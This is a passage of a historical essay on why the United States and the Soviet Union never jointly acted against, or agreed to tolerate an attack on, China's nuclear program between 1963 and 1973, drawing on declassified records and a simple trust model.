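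Even this explanation may credit Soviet leaders with too much coordination. Kosygin had favoured reconciliation with China since 1965, while Brezhnev had been doubtful and the army took a hard line. Louis's article is hard to fit into a single strategy. If Moscow was using threats to get a meeting, it had no obvious reason to publish its most specific threat five days after the meeting. It may have wanted to keep up the pressure until Beijing agreed to formal talks. Or the people behind Louis may have disagreed with Kosygin, or not known what he was doing. The article nearly undid Kosygin's work, since it helped to persuade Mao and Lin that the airport meeting had been a trick. Without records of the Soviet leadership's discussions, nobody can tell whether the threats and diplomacy were parts of one plan or the result of a dispute between factions.

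### Did the threats work?

Gerson calls the crisis a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent do something rather than to deter it. In his account, China ignored the March threats because they came over the radio. It believed the August threats because Moscow had approached foreign governments and an American official had confirmed this. Beijing then began to prepare for war and, two weeks later, agreed to meet Kosygin.

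The dates do not fit this account perfectly. A Chinese statement of 26 June had already cited an American newspaper report of Soviet "soundings" about nuclear war in the Far East, so the Chinese knew of such approaches two months before Helms spoke and had taken few practical steps. On 27 August they set up a group under Zhou to organise air defence and evacuations. This can hardly have been a reaction to Helms, as Gerson presents it, because Helms spoke in Washington on the same date and Beijing was twelve hours ahead. The mobilisation of the border provinces on 28 August could have been a response, although Chinese leaders were already considering defensive measures when the news arrived.

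The fighting of 13 August probably mattered more than Gerson suggests. The mobilisation order also dissolved the mass organisations of the Cultural Revolution, required rival factions to hand back their weapons and sent people back to work. State Department analysts thought at the time that Mao wanted stricter control at home as well as readiness for war.

Chinese leaders had another reason besides fear to see Kosygin. On 7 September, while Mao was still deciding, the Romanian prime minister stopped in Beijing and told Zhou that Nixon wanted better relations with China. Chinese leaders seem to have accepted Kosygin's request partly because a meeting with the Soviet premier might make the Americans keener.

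China did, however, drop a demand it had made since 1964. In May it had insisted that Moscow admit the old treaties were unequal before talks could start, but in October it began talks without that admission. CIA analysts wrote in November that Beijing had "flinched". Fear of an attack explains this concession well, but hopes of impressing Nixon do not explain it.

The border talks began on 20 October and had stalled by December, and the two countries took decades to settle the border. The Soviet government had used the possibility of attacking China's nuclear sites to get these talks, but none of the Soviet notes that Gerson quotes asked China to close a plant, stop testing or limit its arsenal. China tested two more nuclear devices while the two governments were arranging the talks.

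## How Washington answered in 1969

Nobody in Washington formally answered Davydov's question about a Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. Over the next few weeks, American officials came to oppose such an attack, mainly because President Nixon wanted better relations with China. They expressed their opposition much more clearly among themselves than to the Soviets.

### Comparing notes with Dobrynin

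Three months before Davydov's lunch, the two governments had quietly exchanged information about Chinese weapons. On 5 May Llewellyn Thompson, a former American ambassador to Moscow, told Dobrynin that the United States had found about 15 suspected weapons sites along China's border with Mongolia, near a Chinese missile and nuclear test range. Dobrynin did not seem surprised but asked how large they were. On 20 May he passed on Moscow's reply that the Chinese were building 28 half-buried launching pads near Mongolia, and more around Beijing that pointed south-east. Both exchanges are in *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel* (2006), a volume of official American records in the Foreign Relations of the United States series.

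McGeorge Bundy had twice failed to get this kind of private talk with the same ambassador. Moscow's answer was self-interested, since missiles pointing south-east from Beijing threatened Taiwan and American bases, not the Soviet Union. Thompson had volunteered information that an attacker would want, though nothing suggests that he meant to help the Soviets plan an attack.

The State Department had shared more than this under President Johnson. It regularly gave Dobrynin detailed records of American talks with Chinese diplomats in Warsaw, according to Foreign Relations of the United States' *Expansion of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel and Further Discussions on the Middle East* (2006). Officials wanted to calm Soviet suspicions and assumed Moscow already knew some of the contents from Polish eavesdroppers.

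### Why Nixon wanted China left standing

Nixon wanted to deal with Beijing directly. The State Department's historians trace his first signals on trade and travel to a 26 June 1969 order relaxing economic controls against China. At the end of July he began a tour of Asia and Romania, and he asked Pakistan's leader, Yahya Khan, to pass a friendly message to the Chinese.

Air Marshal Nur Khan of Pakistan, who had recently met Zhou Enlai, told Kissinger that Zhou was worried about a Soviet "preemptive attack". Zhou had said that China would respond to one with a war that would "know no boundaries". A State Department cable of 25 August, also published by Burr, noted that Chinese hints of interest in better relations often came with fresh expressions of alarm about the Soviet army. American officials could therefore see that fear of Moscow was making China easier to approach.

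In Romania, the country's leader, Nicolae Ceausescu, told Nixon that the Soviets were tougher and more aggressive than the Chinese. Ceausescu was hardly neutral, since he was resisting Soviet control himself, but Nixon repeated the remark to the National Security Council in San Clemente, California, on 14 August. Nixon thought the Soviets might be developing a "knock them off now" policy towards China. He was "not sure" that it was in America's "long term interest to let the Soviets knock them off". He said officials had to think through whether the world would be safer "with China down" or whether they should keep China strong.

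Nixon called these questions rhetorical, and the minutes in Foreign Relations of the United States record no decision. But he expressed doubts about a Soviet attack four days before Davydov asked about one, so Davydov's question cannot have turned him against the idea.

By 1969 an attack could no longer keep China from getting the bomb, as it might have when Kennedy sent Harriman to Khrushchev, and Washington had more to lose from one. A government study of the Sino-Soviet dispute, which went through several drafts that autumn, found that the dispute benefited the United States mainly by limiting what either country could do against American interests. It had also made Moscow less abrasive towards Washington and might in time do the same for Beijing. The study warned that the Soviets would be harder to deal with if they won a war and set up client governments in China's border provinces.

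Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had seen some use in 1963 for a Chinese bomb that threatened only the Soviet Union, now worked for Kissinger.

Nixon still worried about the Chinese bomb. According to the National Security Archive, he sought a new relationship with China partly to contain a potential nuclear threat. He was using diplomacy to pursue part of what Kennedy had hoped to achieve with Soviet help, but he was trying to live with the Chinese arsenal that Kennedy had wanted to prevent.

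### Whiting's warning and Hyland's memo

Allen Whiting, who had doubted in 1964 that China would build a test tower without a bomb to test, was by now a professor at the University of Michigan. He briefed Kissinger in San Clemente in mid-August. Whiting believed the Soviet deployments pointed to an early attack on China, perhaps on its nuclear facilities and perhaps with nuclear weapons. He suggested steps to discourage a wider war and to reassure the Chinese that Washington was not colluding with Moscow. He also saw an opportunity, because China needed the United States to balance the Soviet Union. Kissinger asked for something in writing to show Nixon, and Whiting stayed up all night writing a report dated 16 August.

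Burr thinks the briefing strongly influenced Kissinger, who acknowledged its importance many years later. He also thinks Kissinger had apparently not known about the Soviet military activity that Whiting described. But Kissinger must have known the outline, because he was in the room on 14 August when Richard Helms, the CIA director, said the Soviets had gone from 15 to 30 divisions on the border and had three new missile sites there. Whiting was wrong to expect an early attack, but his advice about China did not depend on one, because Beijing had reason to want American support as long as it feared Moscow.

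On 28 August, William Hyland, a former CIA analyst on Kissinger's staff, criticised two policies that officials were considering in case of a major Sino-Soviet war: strict impartiality and a slight tilt towards China.

Hyland thought impartiality would be impossible in practice. If the United States opened the planned talks on limiting strategic arms while Soviet forces were attacking China, most of the world would see that as support for Moscow. Refusing to open them would be retaliation. A United Nations resolution condemning the Soviet Union would create the same problem, because Moscow would be delighted if the Americans abstained. Favouring China might poison relations with Moscow for years, and Hyland doubted that Beijing would be grateful. He preferred to judge each step by American interests, which might mean being "mildly pro-Soviet" and mildly pro-Chinese at the same time.

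In this memo he called a short and limited war "by no means a disaster for the US". He wrote that it might bring an early settlement in Vietnam and might even be a "solution" to the problem of Chinese nuclear weapons. Kissinger wrote back, "1st class paper."

Despite his startling phrases, Hyland was not recommending that Washington encourage an attack. He described his view as apparently a minority one. He wrote that if the government seriously wanted credit with the Chinese, it should act to forestall a Soviet strike. He warned that once people learned the Soviets had mentioned a strike to the Americans, Beijing would write the United States off as "Moscow's tacit ally". American newspapers that morning carried Helms's remarks to reporters about the Soviet soundings.

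### Avoiding the appearance of collusion

The State Department's academic consultants met on 29 August and were more worried than Hyland about a Sino-Soviet war. They thought a Soviet attack would badly unsettle both Europe and Asia even if Moscow used only conventional weapons, and they urged the government to "avoid any whiff of collusion" with the Soviets. A few days later Elliot Richardson, the department's second-ranking official, told the American Political Science Association that Washington would not exploit the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a serious breach of the peace.

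On 4 September Kissinger chaired a meeting of the Washington Special Actions Group, a committee of senior officials that planned for crises. The group accepted part of Hyland's argument and concluded that impartiality would in practice help the Soviets. In that case, the summary in Foreign Relations of the United States adds, "we might try to get something from the Soviets". But if Washington called for a ceasefire without condemning the Soviet Union, the Chinese would see collusion. The group wanted separate plans for a full war and for a limited strike on the nuclear sites, though it expected a strike to lead to more fighting. It considered the section on deterring an attack the most urgent part of the draft plan.

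Secretary of State William Rogers was not convinced that there was much of a Soviet threat to China to deter. On 10 September he sent Nixon the record of Davydov's lunch with a list of similar Soviet remarks. In June, for example, a science editor at the newspaper *Izvestia* had asked an American diplomat in Moscow how the United States might react to an attack on China. But a senior Soviet foreign ministry official had just told a Canadian journalist that a strike on the nuclear sites was "unthinkable".

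Rogers doubted that Davydov knew what the Soviet leadership was discussing. He thought Davydov had probably raised the idea to draw out American views on China, and noted that congressional interns had asked Davydov about a Sino-Soviet war only days earlier. Rogers called the lunch and the April remarks in Boston "curiosities rather than signals". His analysts put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". They reasoned that a strike might set off a war the Soviets were not ready for, and that China would probably rebuild its arsenal anyway.

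There were good reasons to doubt an attack, but Rogers based his reading of the soundings on incomplete evidence. He wrote that only the embassy in Rome had answered the department's request to report similar conversations. American diplomats had written up General Krakhmalov's remarks in Tehran on 4 September and Shevchenko's in New York on 5 September, but Rogers mentioned neither. He may not have seen the reports, or may have left them out because neither man had asked about the nuclear sites. They would have made Davydov's question look less isolated.

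Sonnenfeldt and John Holdridge, the China specialist on Kissinger's staff, took the soundings more seriously. In a 12 September memo, they worried the Kremlin might conclude that Washington would tacitly accept an attack. Kissinger wrote in the margin, "I disagree with State analysis. Soviets would not ask such questions lightly."

Kissinger and Rogers disagreed more about whether Davydov's question needed an answer than about whether a Soviet attack was likely. Washington could safely ignore the question if Davydov was merely curious, but if Moscow was considering an attack, it might take American silence for acquiescence.

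Kissinger put this to Nixon on 29 September, more than two weeks later, in a memo that Sonnenfeldt had drafted. He wrote that American reactions could figure in Soviet calculations. The Soviets might also be using their questions to give the impression that they were secretly consulting Washington and that Washington would accept an attack calmly. He expected the main benefit of a clear position to come later, in relations with China, where some officials seemed to want a less ideological policy towards the United States. He asked permission to have the State Department draft guidance for American diplomats "deploring reports" of a Soviet plan to attack.

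Nixon approved, and added that the guidance should refer to "reports which have come here". By then the immediate danger seemed to be passing, since Zhou and Kosygin had already met. Kissinger apparently did not ask Richardson to prepare the guidance until 23 October, three days after the border talks began. Burr could not establish whether the guidance was ever sent.

### What Moscow heard

Holdridge had given the Soviets a mild warning in June, before he joined Kissinger's staff. He told Yuri Linkov, a Soviet diplomat, that a wrong decision by "some junior lieutenant" on the border could start a war that spread to other parts of the world. He meant accidental escalation, not a planned strike. Stearman's reply to Davydov in August was just as cautious. Richardson's speech was firmer than either and came from a much more senior official, but it did not mention China's nuclear plants.

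At dinner in New York on 26 September, Gromyko told Rogers he was gratified to learn from the statements of high officials that Washington neither wanted the conflict to get worse nor sought to exploit it. But he said other American actions made him suspicious. Rogers asked for examples, and Gromyko gave none. The account in Foreign Relations of the United States comes from a letter by a colleague whom Rogers had briefed, and it does not show Rogers saying anything about an attack on nuclear sites.

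The next day Dobrynin came to see Kissinger. Sonnenfeldt had predicted that Dobrynin might bring a message about a pre-emptive strike, and had suggested that Kissinger respond to any such message by explaining the government's public position. Kissinger told Nixon by telephone that afternoon that Dobrynin had asked whether he thought the Soviets were going to attack the Chinese. Kissinger said he had answered that "as a historian" he thought they were considering it.

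This meeting with Dobrynin was the best opportunity anyone had to discourage an attack, and Kissinger seems not to have taken it. Dobrynin might have gathered from Kissinger's reply that Washington was watching closely, but not what the United States would do. Kissinger's formal record of the meeting does not mention China. Two days later he asked Nixon to approve a much clearer message for less senior officials to deliver.

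Nixon met Dobrynin on 20 October, the day the border talks began in Beijing. Dobrynin read a statement from the Soviet leaders warning that anyone in the United States who tried to exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel against Moscow risked "a very grave miscalculation". Nixon replied that his approaches to China were not directed against the Soviet Union, but that he would continue them, first in trade and travel and eventually in diplomacy.

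Nixon also told Dobrynin that within ten years China would be a nuclear power "capable of terrorizing many other countries", and that only China gained from US–Soviet disagreement over Vietnam. He did not mention a Soviet strike. A Soviet official hoping for American sympathy could have found some in these remarks, although Nixon had also made plain that he would not help isolate Beijing. The next day, Kissinger advised him that there was no advantage in giving the Soviets "excessive reassurance".

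None of these records shows an American telling a Soviet official that the United States would oppose or punish an attack on China's nuclear plants, or promising to accept one. The Soviet leaders may have heard even less than the American records suggest. Kissinger points out in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Dobrynin's reports to Moscow mention the two men's conversations about China in these years less often than Kissinger's reports to Nixon do. He also quotes former secretary of state Dean Acheson's remark that nobody comes out second best in his own record of a conversation.

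### Tyler's claim of a Vietnam bargain

The journalist Patrick Tyler argued in *A Great Wall* (1999) that the Nixon administration was willing to accept a Soviet attack on China if Moscow actively helped settle the Vietnam War. Burr calls this thesis controversial.

Some evidence fits this interpretation. Hyland linked a Sino-Soviet war to both Vietnam and the Chinese bomb, and Kissinger praised his paper. The crisis group discussed getting something from Moscow if American neutrality helped the Soviets. An October draft of the government study said that a conventional war confined to the two countries "would not necessarily be disadvantageous to us", partly because both would have less to spare for North Vietnam. On 20 October, Nixon told Dobrynin that if the Soviets helped end the Vietnam War, he might do something for relations "more dramatic than they could now imagine".

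But these officials were mostly considering how to benefit from a war that the Soviets might start anyway, rather than offering to accept one. The same study concluded that the United States had good reason to try to prevent an escalation, since the fighting might spread or become nuclear. Hyland thought it "extremely naive" to expect concessions from Moscow once a major war had begun, so a bargain of the kind Tyler describes would have had to be made before the war. No such offer appears in the published records of Kissinger's and Nixon's talks with Dobrynin that autumn, although both men pressed him hard on Vietnam. Nixon's promise of something dramatic was vague, and he made it in the same meeting in which he insisted on pursuing relations with China.

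Nixon's approval of the guidance deploring an attack also counts against Tyler's claim. The decision was secret, so it was not just a gesture to the Chinese. The records support the weaker claim that some officials could see advantages in a limited war and that Washington was slow to discourage one.

### Liu's claim of a nuclear threat

Liu Chenshan, a Chinese author, gives almost the opposite account. Farley's *1969 Sino-Soviet War* quotes a news report on Liu's articles about the nuclear threats China has faced since 1949. In Liu's version, Soviet diplomats asked Washington to stay neutral in a nuclear attack on China. The Americans replied that if the Soviets attacked, they would launch nuclear missiles at 130 Soviet cities, and Moscow backed down.

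Farley doubts that Nixon would have carried out such a threat. The United States had never promised to defend China, so it would have lost little credibility by doing nothing, and Nixon had every reason to bluff. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether anyone made the threat.

The American records suggest that nobody threatened to destroy 130 Soviet cities if the Soviet Union attacked China. In early September Kissinger's crisis group was still discussing whether to condemn such an attack, and at the end of the month Nixon approved only an expression of disapproval. The Soviet statement of 20 October is even stronger evidence. The Soviet leaders complained in it about American trade policy, NATO, the Middle East, threats against North Vietnam and attempts to profit from the quarrel with China, but they did not mention a threat to their cities, which they would hardly have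 left out.

### The October readiness test

American nuclear forces did go on alert that autumn, which may have made stories like Liu's easier to believe. The alert, known as the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, ran from 13 to 30 October and involved strategic bombers, tactical aircraft, aircraft carriers and missile submarines around the world. The White House kept its purpose secret even from General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Wheeler complained on 6 November that he could not judge whether the test had succeeded, because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

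State Department historians with full access to the classified files later found "no definitive explanation" for the 1969 nuclear alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. They described two theories. Nixon may have wanted the Soviets to believe he was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that they would press its government to negotiate. Or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China.

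Burr and Kimball argue in *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015) that the alert was about Vietnam. Nixon and Kissinger had warned North Vietnam that they would take measures "of great consequence and force" unless it responded to their negotiating demands by 1 November. They had a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine its harbours and bomb its cities early that month. Nixon dropped the plan in October, partly because of large anti-war protests at home, and ordered the alert instead. Burr and Kimball see this as an example of his "Madman Theory", the idea that an opponent would give way if Nixon seemed reckless enough to do anything. During the alert, the US navy also shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong, which fits an effort to put pressure on Hanoi and Moscow over Vietnam better than an effort to protect China.

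The theory about China rests on weaker evidence. American intelligence had reported that Soviet leaders were considering an attack on the Chinese nuclear sites. Kissinger did not mention the alert in his memoirs, but he wrote that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" to show its concern about Soviet threats to the sites. The State Department's historians thought this might be an indirect reference to the alert. But Kissinger wrote his memoirs after the opening to China had made him famous, when he had good reason to present American policy in 1969 as protective of Beijing.

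The dates also favour Vietnam as the reason for the alert. Moscow and Beijing had already agreed to hold talks when it began, and Holdridge wrote on 20 October that a clash seemed less likely than it had a few weeks earlier. Nixon met Dobrynin that same day, a week into the alert. If he had ordered it to protect China, this was the time to say so or hint at it, but he spent much of the meeting on Vietnam. According to Kissinger's briefing notes for the president, Nixon's basic purpose was to keep the Soviets worried about what he might do around 1 November. The next day, in a passage about Vietnam, Kissinger told Nixon that it was essential to keep backing up "our verbal warnings with our present military moves".

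Kissinger did not name the moves, but he was writing about Vietnam while the alert was under way, so the alert was almost certainly meant mainly to influence the war there. Nixon may also have thought that a show of force would make the Soviets more careful about China.

The alert had little visible effect. The CIA reported on 27 October that the Soviets showed no acute concern and that neither the Soviet nor the Chinese press had mentioned the alert. On 18 October, Lin Biao had ordered China's missiles to prepare for launch, so it could have been dangerous if China had misread the American movements.

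### Answering Beijing

By early October Zhou Enlai seemed less convinced that Washington was working with Moscow. He told the French ambassador that the Americans had not tried to "worsen" the Sino-Soviet quarrel and would not gain from a war. Marshall Green, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, reported this to Richardson on 6 October and proposed several friendly gestures, including withdrawing American destroyers from the Taiwan Strait.

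Nixon and Kissinger agreed to withdraw the destroyer patrol, and on 10 October Kissinger asked the Pakistani government to tell the Chinese. The message took some time to arrive. On 19 December Pakistan's ambassador told Kissinger that China had responded directly by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. China also reacted warmly to an American proposal to revive the talks in Warsaw.

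Thompson and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to tell Dobrynin about those talks before the news became public. Sonnenfeldt objected that this would revive a Johnson-era practice, and Rogers agreed. Nixon then ordered that officials should "under no circumstances" tell Dobrynin about the talks or their content. If Dobrynin asked, they were to answer with "nonchalance" that the talks concerned matters of mutual interest.

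Kissinger still saw a danger of a Soviet attack. On 23 December he sent Nixon an analysis, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, which warned that tension on the border might rise again in the spring, when the weather would allow military operations. Talks on limiting strategic arms had opened in Helsinki in November and were due to resume. The analysis suggested that officials in Moscow might see them as "a kind of reinsurance" against an American reaction if the Soviet Union decided to punish China.

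## How far mistrust explains the failure to act

By the end of 1969 each superpower had sounded out the other about China's nuclear program, and neither had agreed to act or to stand aside. Mistrust between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other probably contributed, especially in 1963. But the two governments also wanted different things from China, and more reliable promises would not have changed that.

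### Four possible obstacles

A government may turn down joint action with a rival, or refuse to acquiesce in the rival's attack, for several reasons:

- It fears defection. The rival might leak the deal, come to the third party's aid or exploit the crisis. Political scientists speak of a commitment problem when a promise is hard to believe because the promiser may later gain by breaking it.
- Its interests differ from the rival's. It may not mind the third party's program much, or it may have a use for the third party.
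- It doubts that a strike would work.
- It will not pay the price. The rival wants a concession in return, and the concession is worth more than the rival's help.

The table shows what one would expect to find in the records if each of these had been the main obstacle.

| Main obstacle | 1963 | 1964 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of defection | Khrushchev wants the program stopped but looks for proof of American good faith | Moscow needs less proof, since the split is public and a leak would do less harm | Nixon wants the program stopped but doubts that Moscow would attack only the nuclear plants |
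| Diverging interests | Moscow shows little concern about a Chinese bomb, and not only to Americans | Moscow stays unconcerned although its relations with China are worse | Washington would rather keep China strong |
| Doubt about the strike | American planners hesitate even if Moscow consents | They hesitate more, because the test is near | Soviet planners hesitate even if Washington consents |
| The price | Moscow names a concession and Washington refuses it | Moscow names it again | Washington names a concession and Moscow refuses it |

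Of the possible explanations for the failure to act, diverging interests fit the records best. Soviet officials told the Americans, the Indians and the Chinese that a few Chinese bombs would matter little. Dobrynin still called Chinese nuclear weapons unimportant in 1964, after the Sino-Soviet alliance had collapsed. In August 1969, four days before Davydov asked his question, Nixon was already wondering whether the United States should keep China strong.

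Fear of defection is harder to judge. No American record shows Khrushchev or Dobrynin asking how Washington would keep a secret, or what it would do if China retaliated against the Soviet Union. But they may have avoided such questions because asking would have shown interest. Comparing 1963 with 1964 gives better evidence. By September 1964 a leak would have done Moscow less harm, and Dobrynin felt free to call Mao a megalomaniac, but he was still no more interested in stopping the Chinese bomb.

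American officials had many doubts about a strike, but no Soviet official gave such doubts as a reason for refusing. By 1969 the Americans were attributing similar doubts to Moscow. Burr describes a meeting on 21 June where the State Department's China and Soviet specialists considered a "surgical strike" on the Chinese nuclear plants. They thought Moscow was unlikely to try one because a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. They considered a punitive attack along the border less unlikely.

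These doubts help explain why neither power attacked alone, but they explain less well why each turned the other down. A government that only has to stand aside does not need the attack to succeed, though it would share the blame if the attack failed.

The United States and the Soviet Union bargained very little over terms for joint action. Soviet ambassador Dobrynin came closest in May 1963, when he complained about the proposed NATO Multilateral Force, but Washington never offered to give it up in exchange for Soviet cooperation. In 1964 he dismissed the importance of a Chinese bomb without asking for anything, and the published records from 1969 contain no offer of a trade either.

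### When trust can make a difference

A simple model shows when mistrust can decide the outcome. Its numbers are illustrative. Nobody in Washington or Moscow calculated them, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose a government is considering an arrangement with its rival against a third party's program. Let:

- B be the benefit of delaying the program;
- Cj be the cost of acting if the rival keeps its word;
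- Cb be the higher cost of acting if the rival breaks its word;
- q be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival keeps its word.

The expected cost of acting is q × Cj + (1 − q) × Cb. Waiting counts as zero. The government does better by acting if B is larger than the expected cost, which is true when:

q > (Cb − B) / (Cb − Cj)

With B = 4, Cj = 2 and Cb = 12, the threshold is 8/10, or 80 percent. A government that puts the chance at 70 percent will wait. It would act if the rival could raise that estimate to 90 percent, so in this case mistrust is the obstacle.

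Now suppose the government cares less about the program, so that B = 1. The threshold rises to 1.1, which no probability can reach. Even if the rival were certain to keep its word, the government would lose 2 to gain 1. No amount of trust is enough when B is smaller than Cj.

If B is 4 again but the loss from a broken promise is only 5, the threshold falls to one third. The government can then cooperate even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. The 1963 test ban was closer to this case than to that of an air strike, since a violation would have done only limited harm.

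The model can also include doubts about the strike and demands for concessions. If the strike in the first example has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit drops from 4 to 2 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 1. If the strike is sure to work but the rival demands a concession worth 2, both costs rise by 2 and the threshold is again 1. In either case, a government completely sure of its partner would only break even.

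Joint action required each government to trust the other enough to accept the risk of a broken promise, and those risks may have been very different. If the Soviets had broken a promise to Kennedy, he could have faced war with the Soviet Union as well as China. Khrushchev's colleagues could have learned from a broken American promise that he had consented to an attack on a communist ally.

The model treats q as separate from the rival's interests, but a rival that gains little from an arrangement also has little reason to keep its side of it. Kennedy would have had grounds to doubt a promise from Khrushchev partly because Khrushchev seemed to care so little about the Chinese bomb. Some of the mistrust therefore resulted from diverging interests.

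### Alarmed at different times

Each power was most alarmed about the Chinese program when the other was not.

As early as June 1961, according to Burr and Richelson, the Joint Chiefs predicted that a Chinese bomb would have a "marked impact" on American security, particularly in Asia, but did not explain how. A few months later a State Department report put more weight on the political and psychological effects. It said a test might persuade Asians that communism was the wave of the future and that they should loosen their ties with Washington. Cuba, Laos and Berlin still ranked higher on Kennedy's agenda, but by 1963 he was worried enough about the Chinese program to send Harriman to Khrushchev.

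Khrushchev had much less to gain. He thought a serious Chinese arsenal was many years away, and consenting to an attack would have done him serious harm even if the Americans had kept every promise. The Americans could have kept his consent secret, but they could not have hidden that Soviet forces did nothing while American aircraft bombed an ally. His position was probably closer to the example in which B is 1 than to the one in which B is 4.

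By September 1964 senior American officials were also less alarmed. President Johnson's advisers preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. They were still willing to explore action with Moscow, which suggests that Soviet participation would have reduced the drawbacks enough to interest them. But Dobrynin's answer gave no sign that Moscow saw any benefit. Burr and Richelson write that after the test Washington looked for ways to slow China's program through trade controls. These controls delayed the program less than bombing might have, but they did not depend on a Soviet promise to stay out of a war.

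In 1969 the positions were reversed. After the fighting on Zhenbao Island, some Soviet officials saw China as a reckless neighbour with a growing nuclear force, while Nixon had begun to see it as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Even if Moscow had kept its promise, bombing only the nuclear plants and then withdrawing, the attack would have weakened that counterweight, so Nixon too would have lost a good deal.

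The United States and the Soviet Union were interested in acting at different times, partly because of the Sino-Soviet quarrel. Kennedy had hoped that hostility between Moscow and Beijing would bring the Soviet Union over to his side. By 1969 that hostility was deep enough for a Soviet diplomat to ask about bombing China, but it had also made China useful to Washington, which gave Nixon a reason to object. If Chinese soldiers had ambushed a Soviet patrol in early 1963, while Kennedy was alarmed and China had no bomb, the two governments might both have wanted to act. Their mistrust would then have mattered much more.

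Neither power was ever completely indifferent to China's nuclear program. Thomas Hughes suspected in 1963 that Soviet leaders privately dreaded a Chinese bomb, and Nixon told Dobrynin in October 1969 that China would be able to terrorize many countries within ten years. Both governments would probably have been pleased if the program had failed on its own, but that is very different from being willing to accept the consequences of an attack.

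### The Soviet proposals of 1970 to 1973

US–Soviet relations improved in the early 1970s, and in those years the Soviets made several proposals with provisions that would have aligned the two powers against third countries. Washington rejected those provisions each time. If mistrust had been the main obstacle to joint action against China, Washington should have become more willing to act with Moscow as relations improved.

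The first came at the strategic arms talks in Vienna in April 1970, where deputy foreign minister Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet delegation and Gerard Smith led the American one. Smith's telegram of 30 April, which the editors quote in a note to his *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), summarises Semenov's request for measures that the two powers would take "jointly and individually". Most concerned accidental or unauthorised missile launches, but Semenov also wanted to reduce the risk of war from a "provocative attack by a third party". His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which had no obvious connection with China.

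Washington was wary even of the technical part. Smith's superiors had him revise his statement for 12 May so that it would not suggest the two powers might set up joint systems to deal with accidental or unauthorized launches, according to the National Security Archive's *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973).

In June 1970 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow would accept a limited agreement under which each side kept missile defences only against attacks by third countries. The State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* shows that when Kissinger passed this on to Nixon, the president wrote "very significant! China" beside it. Britain and France were the only other third countries that had openly tested nuclear weapons by then, and Nixon was evidently sure that Moscow meant China.

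Semenov then handed Smith a note at a concert. On 9 July Kissinger told Dobrynin that the note seemed almost to propose "a form of alliance" against countries that had engaged in provocative acts. He had no great objection to the two governments notifying each other of accidents, but he said the political cooperation Moscow was suggesting would significantly change international relations as they had developed since the war. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Dobrynin's reply that the delegation in Vienna had written the clause, that he had had his own doubts about it, and that Moscow would drop it if Washington objected. Yet he also said that an agreement on provocative attack was the main political point for his government.

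Kissinger did distrust Soviet promises, and he said so in the same conversation. When Dobrynin said Kissinger knew the Soviet Union did not intend to strike first, Kissinger replied that he "knew no such thing", given the missiles it was deploying. He wanted limits on those missiles before he would accept limits on American defences. But he objected to an agreement on provocative attacks because of what it would mean even if both sides kept it, and he did not say that Moscow might break it.

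The two governments later settled much of their dispute about missiles, a subject on which Kissinger had openly voiced mistrust. In May 1972 they signed agreements limiting missile defences and offensive missiles. Accidents were easier to agree on. On 20 July 1970 Kissinger offered to separate questions that concerned only the two powers, such as unauthorized launches, from those that affected other countries. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement to notify each other of accidental launches, and a broken promise would have done little harm to either side. They never agreed to act together against a provocative third country.

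Kissinger's rejection in July 1970 was not quite final. He told Dobrynin that such an important political matter belonged at a higher level, and he used it to press for a summit between Nixon and the Soviet leaders that year. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *The New Balance in Asia* that Nixon was in no particular hurry for détente with Moscow, partly because he wanted to approach China first. Kissinger may have been keeping the Soviets interested without meaning to give them what they wanted. The same book cites a 1 July interview in which Nixon treated the Sino-Soviet dispute, and better American relations with China, as ways to make Moscow more manageable. If Nixon thought this, he had good reason to refuse an alliance against China even if he trusted the Soviets to honour it.

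Moscow tried a different approach in May 1972, when it gave Kissinger a draft treaty on nuclear weapons. Dobrynin handed him a further message from the Soviet leaders on 7 September, listed in the State Department's *Post-Moscow Summit Discussions and Issues, June–August 1972*. The State Department's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), dated 13 September, sets out Washington's conditions. Despite its heading, it begins by reporting that "the President has considered our discussions" and reads as an American reply. The agreement must not imply a condominium, in which the two powers would jointly set and enforce rules for everyone else. It also must not rule out nuclear war between them while "leaving open the option of nuclear war against third countries".

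Neither condition has much to do with cheating. If the United States and the Soviet Union had promised only not to use nuclear weapons against each other, and both had kept the promise, Moscow would have had less reason to fear an American nuclear response to an attack on China. Washington worried that even a reliable agreement would leave Moscow freer to attack.

The Soviet foreign minister, Gromyko, could see that relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China had changed. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on one of his talks with Kissinger about the nuclear understanding records him remarking over cocktails that the Americans had much better relations with the Chinese than the Soviets did.

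In May 1973 Kissinger met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at Zavidovo, a hunting preserve outside Moscow. The State Department notes that on 5 May they talked mainly about the agreement to prevent nuclear war. Brezhnev also spoke to Kissinger privately, apparently while they were hunting. When Kissinger reported to Nixon, they discussed these private remarks, a possible Soviet attack on China, the need for US–Soviet cooperation and the "prevention of PRC [People's Republic of China] nuclear program". The log of the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 916, Conversation 14 (916-014b)* lists these topics only as headings, without Brezhnev's words or Kissinger's answer. But the headings suggest that Brezhnev himself had now raised the subject that Kennedy had sent Harriman to raise with Khrushchev ten years earlier.

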